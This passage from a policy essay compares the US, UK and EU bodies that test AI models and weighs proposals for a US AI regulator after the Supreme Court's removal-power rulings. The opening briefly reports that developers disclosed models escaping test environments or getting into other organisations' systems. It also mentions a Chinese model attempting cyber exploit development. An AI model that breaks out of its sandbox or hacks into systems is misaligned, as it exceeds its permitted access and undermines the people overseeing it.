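After these clashes the administration turned to a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in September. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems, so the accord includes a promise that models will not hack into systems in unintended ways. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text allows that governments might one day turn its measures into law, as Mascellino notes.

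None of the accord's four layers of control requires a government tester. Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

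Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Five days later he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI work and keep America in the lead. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as the task force's leader, along with three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

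The Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Pinchot and Wiley gathered similarly varied supporters, but here they would be advising the president's own staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers the Force would have. The administration's December deadline for the companies to hire outside auditors suggests that the administration means to follow up the accord, but by negotiating with the companies. Trump has separately asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

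### Would moving closer to the president help?

In October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The change was modest, because Lutnick had already invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. In November two former officials described the arrangement to the Associated Press as an informal request that staff report to a White House office.

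Critics fear that the White House could change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the Commerce Department had coordinated badly with the people who make AI policy. The Fable episode supports the argument for being closer, since the officials who acted on Jassy's phone call might have made a better decision with advice from an experienced tester. The centre also had little independence to lose, with $10 million a year and no director, and being in the Commerce Department had not prevented the order to stop publishing.

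But influence that depends on particular people can disappear when they leave, as Pinchot's did after Roosevelt left office. In November, Trump replaced Cairncross, one of the centre's two new patrons, with the Pentagon's chief information officer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Pinchot's service survived his dismissal because it had other supporters by then, but the centre has had less chance to find any.

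Moving closer to the White House could also bring the centre closer to the companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI still had to delay GPT-5.6 despite the donation. But a tester whose superiors work for the president cannot easily publish a damaging result about the company of one of his largest donors, even if nobody tells the tester not to.

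### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. It became the AI Safety Institute that November. The Labour government that followed kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Like CAISI, it has no statute of its own. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could reorganise or close it without a vote in Parliament.

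The institute has far more money, roughly $80 million a year if the Associated Press's comparison is right, and more than 100 technical staff. Some of its senior researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which does not seem to have troubled ministers as Burns's background troubled the White House. Their experience makes the institute less dependent on companies to explain results, a dependence that was the FAA's weakness with Boeing. It also means companies can offer them well-paid jobs, so the worry about future employers applies here too.

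Despite its expertise, the institute has no legal right of access to companies' models. In April 2024, five months after leading developers had promised governments early access to their models, Politico reported that most of them had yet to give the British testers any. Cooperation improved later that year, when the institute took part in the joint tests of Claude and o1. The companies had become more willing to give access, but no law would stop them from withdrawing it.

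The institute publishes a lot of research, including methods that other testers can copy. When it draws on confidential access, it often describes trends across the industry instead of grading each company's product. For example, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described trends across more than 30 models it had tested. The report was useful to governments, but a customer choosing between two models would have learned little from it.

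Support from both main parties protects the institute from the upheaval CAISI has had. Its other allies are mostly specialists, including the security services, academics who receive its grants and foreign governments that lack their own testers. Few voters would notice if it closed. Its department wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the day it announced the institute's new name. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business have helped pay for a research fund that the institute runs. The money goes to outside researchers and not to the institute's testers, which limits the danger, but it would still make a public dispute with either company more awkward.

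### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

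The Act gives the AI Office powers that its American and British counterparts lack. It can require a developer to hand over documents, and can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If a developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Developers face no penalty for refusing to cooperate with the American and British bodies.

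| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision, no statute | Ministerial decision, no statute | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Place in government | NIST, in the Commerce Department, with senior staff reportedly answering to the White House | Science and technology ministry | The Commission's digital department |
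| Staff | Small, with recent departures and an acting head | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125, of whom only some work on model safety |
| Budget | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | About €46.5 million at its launch |
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can demand information and access, mainly once a model is on the market |
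| Power to compel | None of its own | None | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal |
| Freedom to publish | Officials ordered a pause in June 2026, though some reports have appeared | Publishes often, with confidential results usually grouped together | Must protect trade secrets, but must also publish a list of systemic-risk models |

The AI Office has the most legal power of the three, but it is not independent, because it is part of the Commission, whose politically appointed members decide on fines. They also negotiate trade with the United States, and the Trump administration has attacked European digital rules as unfair to American companies. A large fine on OpenAI or Google would therefore be a diplomatic decision as well as a technical one. By contrast, the EU's treaties forbid the European Central Bank to take instructions from governments or the Commission.

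The EU's AI Office also promotes the industry it supervises, with some units supporting AI research and helping companies adopt AI while others enforce the AI Act. Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission because it similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The risk of capture is somewhat smaller in Brussels because the biggest AI developers are American, so European officials have less reason to protect their profits. The risk would be greater if the office had to punish Mistral, the French company that many politicians see as Europe's best hope of competing.

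Writers, musicians and publishers are natural allies for the EU's AI Office, since the AI Act makes developers disclose what kinds of material they train on. So are consumer groups, the members of the European Parliament who wrote the law, and businesses that build on a model and need its developer to explain how it works. This coalition is broader than the British institute's, but its members want different things. Many copyright holders thought the code of practice was too weak, while some of the companies that would gain from better documentation signed the 2025 letter asking the EU to pause the Act. In Carpenter's theory, an agency benefits from allies who agree on little else, but they must agree that it is worth defending.

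### What OpenAI's support is worth

Politicians from both parties have spoken up for CAISI. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announces a letter that Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sent in June to Kratsios and Cairncross rather than to the Commerce Department, so he evidently knew they were in charge. Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Department in August to justify three things that news outlets had reported: the White House had ousted two directors, the centre had taken down documents about its testing agreements, and its reports had been blocked.

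Both men appealed to rivalry with China. Budd wanted publication in order to keep America's competitive edge, and Khanna criticised the centre for withholding findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. Khanna also cited the joint British-American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards did "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Both are allies, but they would probably defend a report on a Chinese model more readily than one that embarrassed OpenAI or Google.

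The centre could find more allies if the public saw its work. The Associated Press contrasts it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Car buyers can use those results, so they have a reason to care whether the agency survives. AI testing has a similar potential audience, since 73 per cent of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But a centre that cannot publish its work can earn a reputation only among those who see it, mostly officials and the companies it tests.

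OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and it has good commercial reasons to do so. A capable tester could replace sudden export controls and phone calls with a process that companies can plan for. Customers may trust a model more if a government has examined it, just as vaccine makers in 2020 benefited from public trust in the FDA. OpenAI can also point to federal testing when it argues against separate state rules. None of these reasons conflicts with the public interest, and the request does not show that OpenAI has captured anyone.

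OpenAI's support for the US testing centre shows what kind of tester the company can accept. The centre tests models by invitation, reports to officials in private and cannot delay a release on its own authority. More funding for it would place almost no burden on OpenAI and might improve the tests. Congress is considering bills for a successor body. A company's support for that body would be more informative if it extended to compulsory access to the company's unreleased models and the testers' right to publish over the company's objections, because the company would be giving up its best protection against an unfavourable result.

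## Proposals for a US AI regulator after Trump v. Slaughter

Several bills in Congress would replace or strengthen CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which was called CAISI until September 2026. A few years ago, their sponsors could have used the old American model of a regulator run by commissioners whom the president can remove only for cause. Two Supreme Court decisions on 29 June 2026 almost certainly rule this out for AI.

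### The end of for-cause protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices monopolies and deceptive business practices, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Its 1914 statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. The Supreme Court had ruled unanimously in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) that Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss an FTC commissioner over policy, but it overruled that decision by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

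Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, so an official who enforces the law is using the president's power. Voters can judge how the president uses that power only if the president can remove the officials who exercise it. When something goes wrong, Roberts wrote, voters then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also doubted that for-cause protection produces neutral experts, because commissioners who need not please the president still depend on Congress. The history of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which was independent of the president but took orders from congressional coalitions, supports his doubt.

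Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts and added that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman who seems to have owed his job mainly to his loyalty to the Republican Party. Humphrey also had close ties to north-western lumber companies, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed. For-cause protection would have made a commissioner who favoured those companies just as hard to remove as an honest one.

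Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on this model since 1887. They wanted some decisions to depend on expertise and law, and feared that a president could otherwise use a regulator to punish enemies and reward friends. She pointed out that the model's other safeguards fail without for-cause protection. A law can reserve seats for both parties, but a president can then dismiss everyone from the other party, and the FTC was down to two commissioners, both Republicans. Sotomayor left open whether independent agencies serve the public better, which she thought the elected branches should decide because voters can hold them responsible.

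Roberts's argument is strongest where voters can see what the president did. If a president overruled testers and a model then caused a disaster, voters would know whom to blame. But most decisions about AI models are confidential. Outsiders still cannot tell, for example, why the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Voters also choose a president on many issues at once, and a president in a second term cannot run again.

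The ruling also lets a president remove a commissioner who serves the industry, but it means that companies need to persuade only the president to get rid of a strict one. Marty Makary, the former head of the FDA, says lobbyists got rid of him this way. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects policy to change more often, which may give some companies a reason to want a steadier regulator.

Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Legislators designing an AI regulator know that presidents will control it. The president will be able to block or allow anything they give the regulator the power to block, and Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take that power back over a veto.

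### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5 to 4 the same day, the Supreme Court (2026) left the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection in place. Trump had tried to dismiss a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before joining the Fed. The Court let her stay in office while her case continues. It held that she was owed an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it, and that a social media post telling her to resign did not meet that requirement.

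Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. They treated the Fed differently mostly for historical reasons. The founders had created the First Bank of the United States, which influenced the money supply and was free from presidential control, and Congress later did the same with the Second Bank. The Court saw the Fed as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, thought the two rulings were in "serious tension", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

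There is a reasonable economic case for treating an AI regulator like the Fed, because politicians face much the same temptation over risky models as over interest rates. But the Court relied on history, and the Congressional Research Service expects it to look for precedents from the founding era when it judges other agencies. No early American institution decided whether companies could release a dangerous new technology. Congress could not easily protect an AI regulator by putting it inside the Fed, because a footnote in *Cook* declines to approve giving the Fed regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

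The *Slaughter* majority also said that an agency uses executive power if it applies a law to private parties, for instance by issuing binding rules, judging violations or suing companies. A regulator that could stop a company from releasing a model would clearly do this, but a body that only investigated and reported to Congress might not. The Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president.

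Congress could therefore assign the testing of models to a body that answers to Congress and publishes its findings, while an official whom the president could dismiss decides whether to block a release. The president could still ignore the findings but could not easily change them. However, courts have not decided whether such a body could force companies to hand over unreleased models. Congress could also cut the body's funding, as it did in 1995 to close its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since the 1970s.

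### The plans before Congress

The law professor Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulations in the Obama White House, proposed a new commission in September. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) suggests five members, because a group deliberates more than a single head and brings in more points of view. Sunstein accepts that Congress probably cannot protect them from dismissal. The president could instead publicly promise to treat them as protected, although nobody could enforce the promise.

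Such conventions have sometimes worked. The SEC's statute contains no explicit for-cause protection for its members, yet presidents treated them as protected for decades. But those presidents also had reason to think that courts would side with a dismissed commissioner. A president would have no such reason now, and one president's promise would not bind the next.

Three bills offer more detail. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints and can dismiss at will. The bills differ on who tests the models and what happens after the tests.

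| Plan | Who would be in charge | Who would test models | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Five members whom the president could dismiss | Left open, though it could investigate and demand reports | Imminent or catastrophic threats, by emergency order, with licensing left open |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Commerce Department | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
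| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | The release of any advanced model it has not approved |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's gatekeeping power, since developers would need approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three because its evaluators would also test models a company meant to use only internally. It would let the Commerce Department's testing body limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties.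 The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the July version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". Under that version, anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-wrote the July version. Trahan is still talking to him about the revised version, but he has not formally joined it.

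Sunstein raises the possibility of making AI companies pay for the regulator but does not take a position. The law would need to fix the amount, or companies could bargain over it every few years, as drug companies do with the FDA. Without dedicated funding, an office in the Commerce Department depends on Congress's annual budget. The department's current testing body gets $10 million, far too little to keep evaluators in every large AI company.

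Evaluators who worked inside companies would learn far more than the government's testers do now, and companies would find it harder to hide information as Boeing did. But the evaluators would also work alongside the people they were judging. The New York Fed's staff were in a similar position at the big banks, and David Beim's study found them too deferential. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or two would help.

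Sunstein's plan does not mention officials who later join the industry. General federal law already forbids former officials to represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, but it lets them work for that company. A stricter rule bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank within a year of overseeing it. Congress could copy that rule for the SAFE AI Act's evaluators, who would do similar work.

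Senate negotiators were working on a different bargain. In September they wanted AI companies to owe the public a duty of care and the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By October a reported bill from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, seemed far from a deal (Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Opponents blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board in September. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

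The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The president could dismiss the department's secretary like any other. But a statutory ban would give officials less room to favor companies than a licensing system would, because no official could approve a banned system. The department would still have to judge which systems the ban covered, and a president could decline to enforce it.

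AI companies are also writing proposals. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. If so, Anthropic's general support for regulation is a poor guide to how much control it would accept over its own models.

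Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but a law limiting Trump's influence over the regulator would still need his signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto.

### Seats, votes and silence

Congress can still make a commission harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists some ways. The Senate can refuse to confirm a president's nominees. A statute can require a quorum (a minimum number of members) before a commission acts, or require more than a simple majority vote so that at least one member from the other party must agree.

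These rules can prevent an agency from acting but cannot make it act. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes from its six members to open an investigation, and no more than three members may belong to one party. It often deadlocked with all six seats filled, and in 2025 it lost its quorum after Trump removed one commissioner and others left.

If an AI regulator's commission lacked a quorum, the effect would depend on whether companies need its approval to release a model. If they do, the commission could approve nothing, so AI companies would press the president and the Senate to fill the seats. If companies may release any model that the regulator has not blocked, they gain from empty seats, and a president who wanted to help them could dismiss enough members to prevent a quorum. Requiring votes from both parties also makes more sense for approving a model than for stopping one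 in an emergency.

### Findings, money and court orders

A legal duty to publish test results would make interference easier to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles US jobs figures, announces its publication dates well in advance. In August 2025 it published weak figures on schedule, and Trump fired its commissioner the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. Within two months he withdrew his nominee to replace her, after criticism from economists and doubts among senators. The commissioner still lost her job, but the public saw the figures and knew why she was fired. When officials told the Commerce Department's AI testers in June to pause their reports, outsiders could not tell which findings they were missing.

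A duty to publish needs exceptions for details that would help attackers. The law could require a short public notice for each model stating that it had been tested, which kinds of danger the tests covered and whether the testers objected to release. If the government released the model despite an objection, the law could require the responsible official to sign a public explanation. This would help voters know whom to blame, which Roberts's argument for presidential control depends on.

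Secure funding has a more mixed record. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 and funded it through the Federal Reserve, so that legislators could not cut its money in each year's budget. This did little to protect the bureau from the president. In February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to ask the Fed for the next instalment and told staff to stop nearly all their work. That July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Fixed funding would work better if the money arrived automatically and the statute required the regulator to spend it on testing.

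Courts can enforce some of an agency's duties even when its leaders would rather not act. After the 1962 drug law, the FDA was slow to remove old drugs that its expert panels had found ineffective. The American Public Health Association sued, and in 1972 a federal court found the delay unlawful and set the agency a timetable. In 2013, a lawsuit also defeated the health secretary's order on emergency contraception, even though the president could fire the FDA's commissioner without cause.

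Whether courts could force the regulator to act would depend heavily on the statute's wording. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should usually not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. A court would therefore have little basis for ordering an examination if the statute said the regulator "may" examine a model, but it could enforce a clear duty if the statute said the regulator "shall" publish its results within 60 days. Courts could order the regulator to carry out a test and publish the result, but would have trouble making it test well.

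AI companies could also challenge the regulator in court. They have more lawyers than any campaign group, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A regulator whose every order faced a lawsuit might become as hesitant as the examiners who supervised Silicon Valley Bank, even if it won most of its cases. Congress could reduce this risk by letting emergency orders take effect while courts review them.

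### Giving the public a seat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a third party to dealings between a regulator and a company. They called this tripartism. A public interest group would get three rights:

- **Information:** It could see everything the regulator sees.
- **Negotiation:** It could take part when the regulator and the company make a deal.
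- **Enforcement:** It could sue the company under the same law as the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite saw that the same conditions encourage both cooperation and capture. A regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can solve problems without going to court, but the company can also use the relationship to obtain favours. Tripartism keeps the relationship but adds a public interest group that can expose or challenge a bad deal. A company that wanted leniency would have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Because the group can be captured too, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

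The nearest working example is the consumer advocate in American utility regulation. More than 40 states have an office that represents customers when an electricity or gas company asks to raise its prices. Its lawyers and economists can question the company's witnesses, examine its accounts and appeal the decision. In a 2002 study of electricity regulation, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that commissions allowed utilities lower profits in states with an advocate. States that create such an office may already be tougher on utilities, which could explain part of the difference.

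A study of Florida comes closer to showing an advocate's effect. Stephen Littlechild, a former head of Britain's electricity regulator, found that settlements negotiated by the state's Office of Public Counsel produced most of the savings from price cuts there over about 25 years. The advocate therefore influenced prices rather than only objecting to the commission's decisions.

The Clean Water Act of 1972 made factories report what they discharged into rivers, opened the reports to the public and let citizens sue polluters. When the Reagan administration brought far fewer enforcement cases in the early 1980s, groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the factories themselves, using the reports as evidence.

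An AI version of the utility advocate could be a public office with staff cleared to see confidential test results. It could object to a release and appeal if the regulator ignored the objection. A compulsory levy on developers could fund it. Its job would be harder than a utility advocate's because it couldn't measure its success by the money customers save. It would also need limits on how long it could delay a release, since a group that opposed AI altogether might object to every model. The president could probably dismiss the head of a federal office, so Congress might give some of the same rights to state attorneys general or outside groups.

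Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), Congress cannot let just anyone sue, because the Constitution requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. Someone who fears a future AI catastrophe would probably not meet that requirement. A plaintiff denied information that the law requires to be public has a better chance, because the Supreme Court accepted that kind of injury in a 1998 campaign finance case. Legal duties to publish information would therefore help outside groups get into court as well as give them evidence.

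### States as a second regulator

State laws are the one substitute for for-cause protection that the president cannot weaken by firing someone, because state officials do not work for him. States have kept passing AI laws while the Trump administration has tried to remove rules it considers burdensome (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). Illinois passed a frontier model safety bill in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

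A federal regulator can loosen restraints on an industry by overriding state laws, as happened in American mortgage lending. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) compared states with and without such laws. In the states that had them, national banks began to offer more mortgages with penalties for early repayment. Where these banks were major lenders, their competitors also turned to riskier loans.

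Developers reasonably object to fifty sets of rules, which cost small companies the most. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quoted Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter of the July FRONTIER Act, praising its uniform standards. That version would have overridden state law on three specific functions. The Senate negotiators' draft would have displaced stronger state laws, but none of the three bills in December would.

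States also have limits as regulators. California earns a great deal of tax from AI companies, and no state has the federal government's classified knowledge of cyberattacks or biological weapons. A sensible compromise would let a federal standard replace state rules only while the federal regulator was enforcing it. If a president stopped enforcement, the state rules would apply again, so AI companies that wanted uniform rules would have a reason to defend the federal regulator.

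### Who would defend an AI regulator?

The FDA's history suggests that legal protections last longer when people outside government would fight for them. Several groups could support an AI regulator, and each would want something in return.

| Possible ally | What it could offer | What it would probably want | The danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | Technical skill and the trust of both parties | Secrecy, and early knowledge of dangerous abilities | The public sees no findings |
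| Insurers | Higher premiums for companies with poor test results | Data on accidents and clear rules on liability | Neglect of disasters that nobody can insure |
| Scientists | Independent judgement of the tests | Access to models, research money and freedom to publish | Many rely on AI companies for money or computing power |
| Unions | Members and votes in every state | A say in how employers use AI | Disputes about jobs crowd out safety |
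| Parents' groups | Public sympathy that politicians fear to lose | Quick action on chatbots that harm children | Less attention to rarer and larger risks |
| Businesses that use AI | Commercial weight outside the AI industry | Reliable documentation and one set of national rules | Pressure for fast approval |

Some of these groups have begun to work together. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026) signed by groups including Consumer Reports; Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology; the left-leaning Demand Progress Action; and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent evaluations of companies, and let states go further. Wiley's coalition for the 1906 food and drug law was similarly mixed. But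 signing a letter takes little effort, and most of these groups have never had to defend an agency against a president.

From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, which were prone to explode, because it would have to pay for the damage. AI insurers would have a similar motive to inspect models if the law made developers pay for the harm their models cause, as the SAFE AI Act would. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some AI researchers fear, so insurers would have the strongest motive to prevent frequent accidents of moderate size.

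Security agencies would be an AI regulator's most powerful but most awkward allies. They know how to test models' hacking skills, and both parties listen to them. But they also use AI models, work for the president and have reasons to keep a model's abilities secret. A regulator that relied mainly on them could become useful to the White House without anyone else knowing whether it did its job. Unions would instead push the regulator to protect workers, much like the contract limits on studios' use of AI that Hollywood's writers won after a strike in 2023.

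The allies would also disagree about important parts of the law. Parents and scientists want published findings, which security agencies would often resist. Businesses that use AI prefer uniform national rules, while the September letter defended state laws. Carpenter's theory treats such disagreement as useful, but it helps only if each group benefits enough from the regulator to want to keep it. The regulator could start with chatbots that children use and publish results that parents can act on, as car buyers use crash tests. Parents who relied on those results would have a reason to object if a president tried to close the office, including the part that tests whether models can help people make biological weapons.
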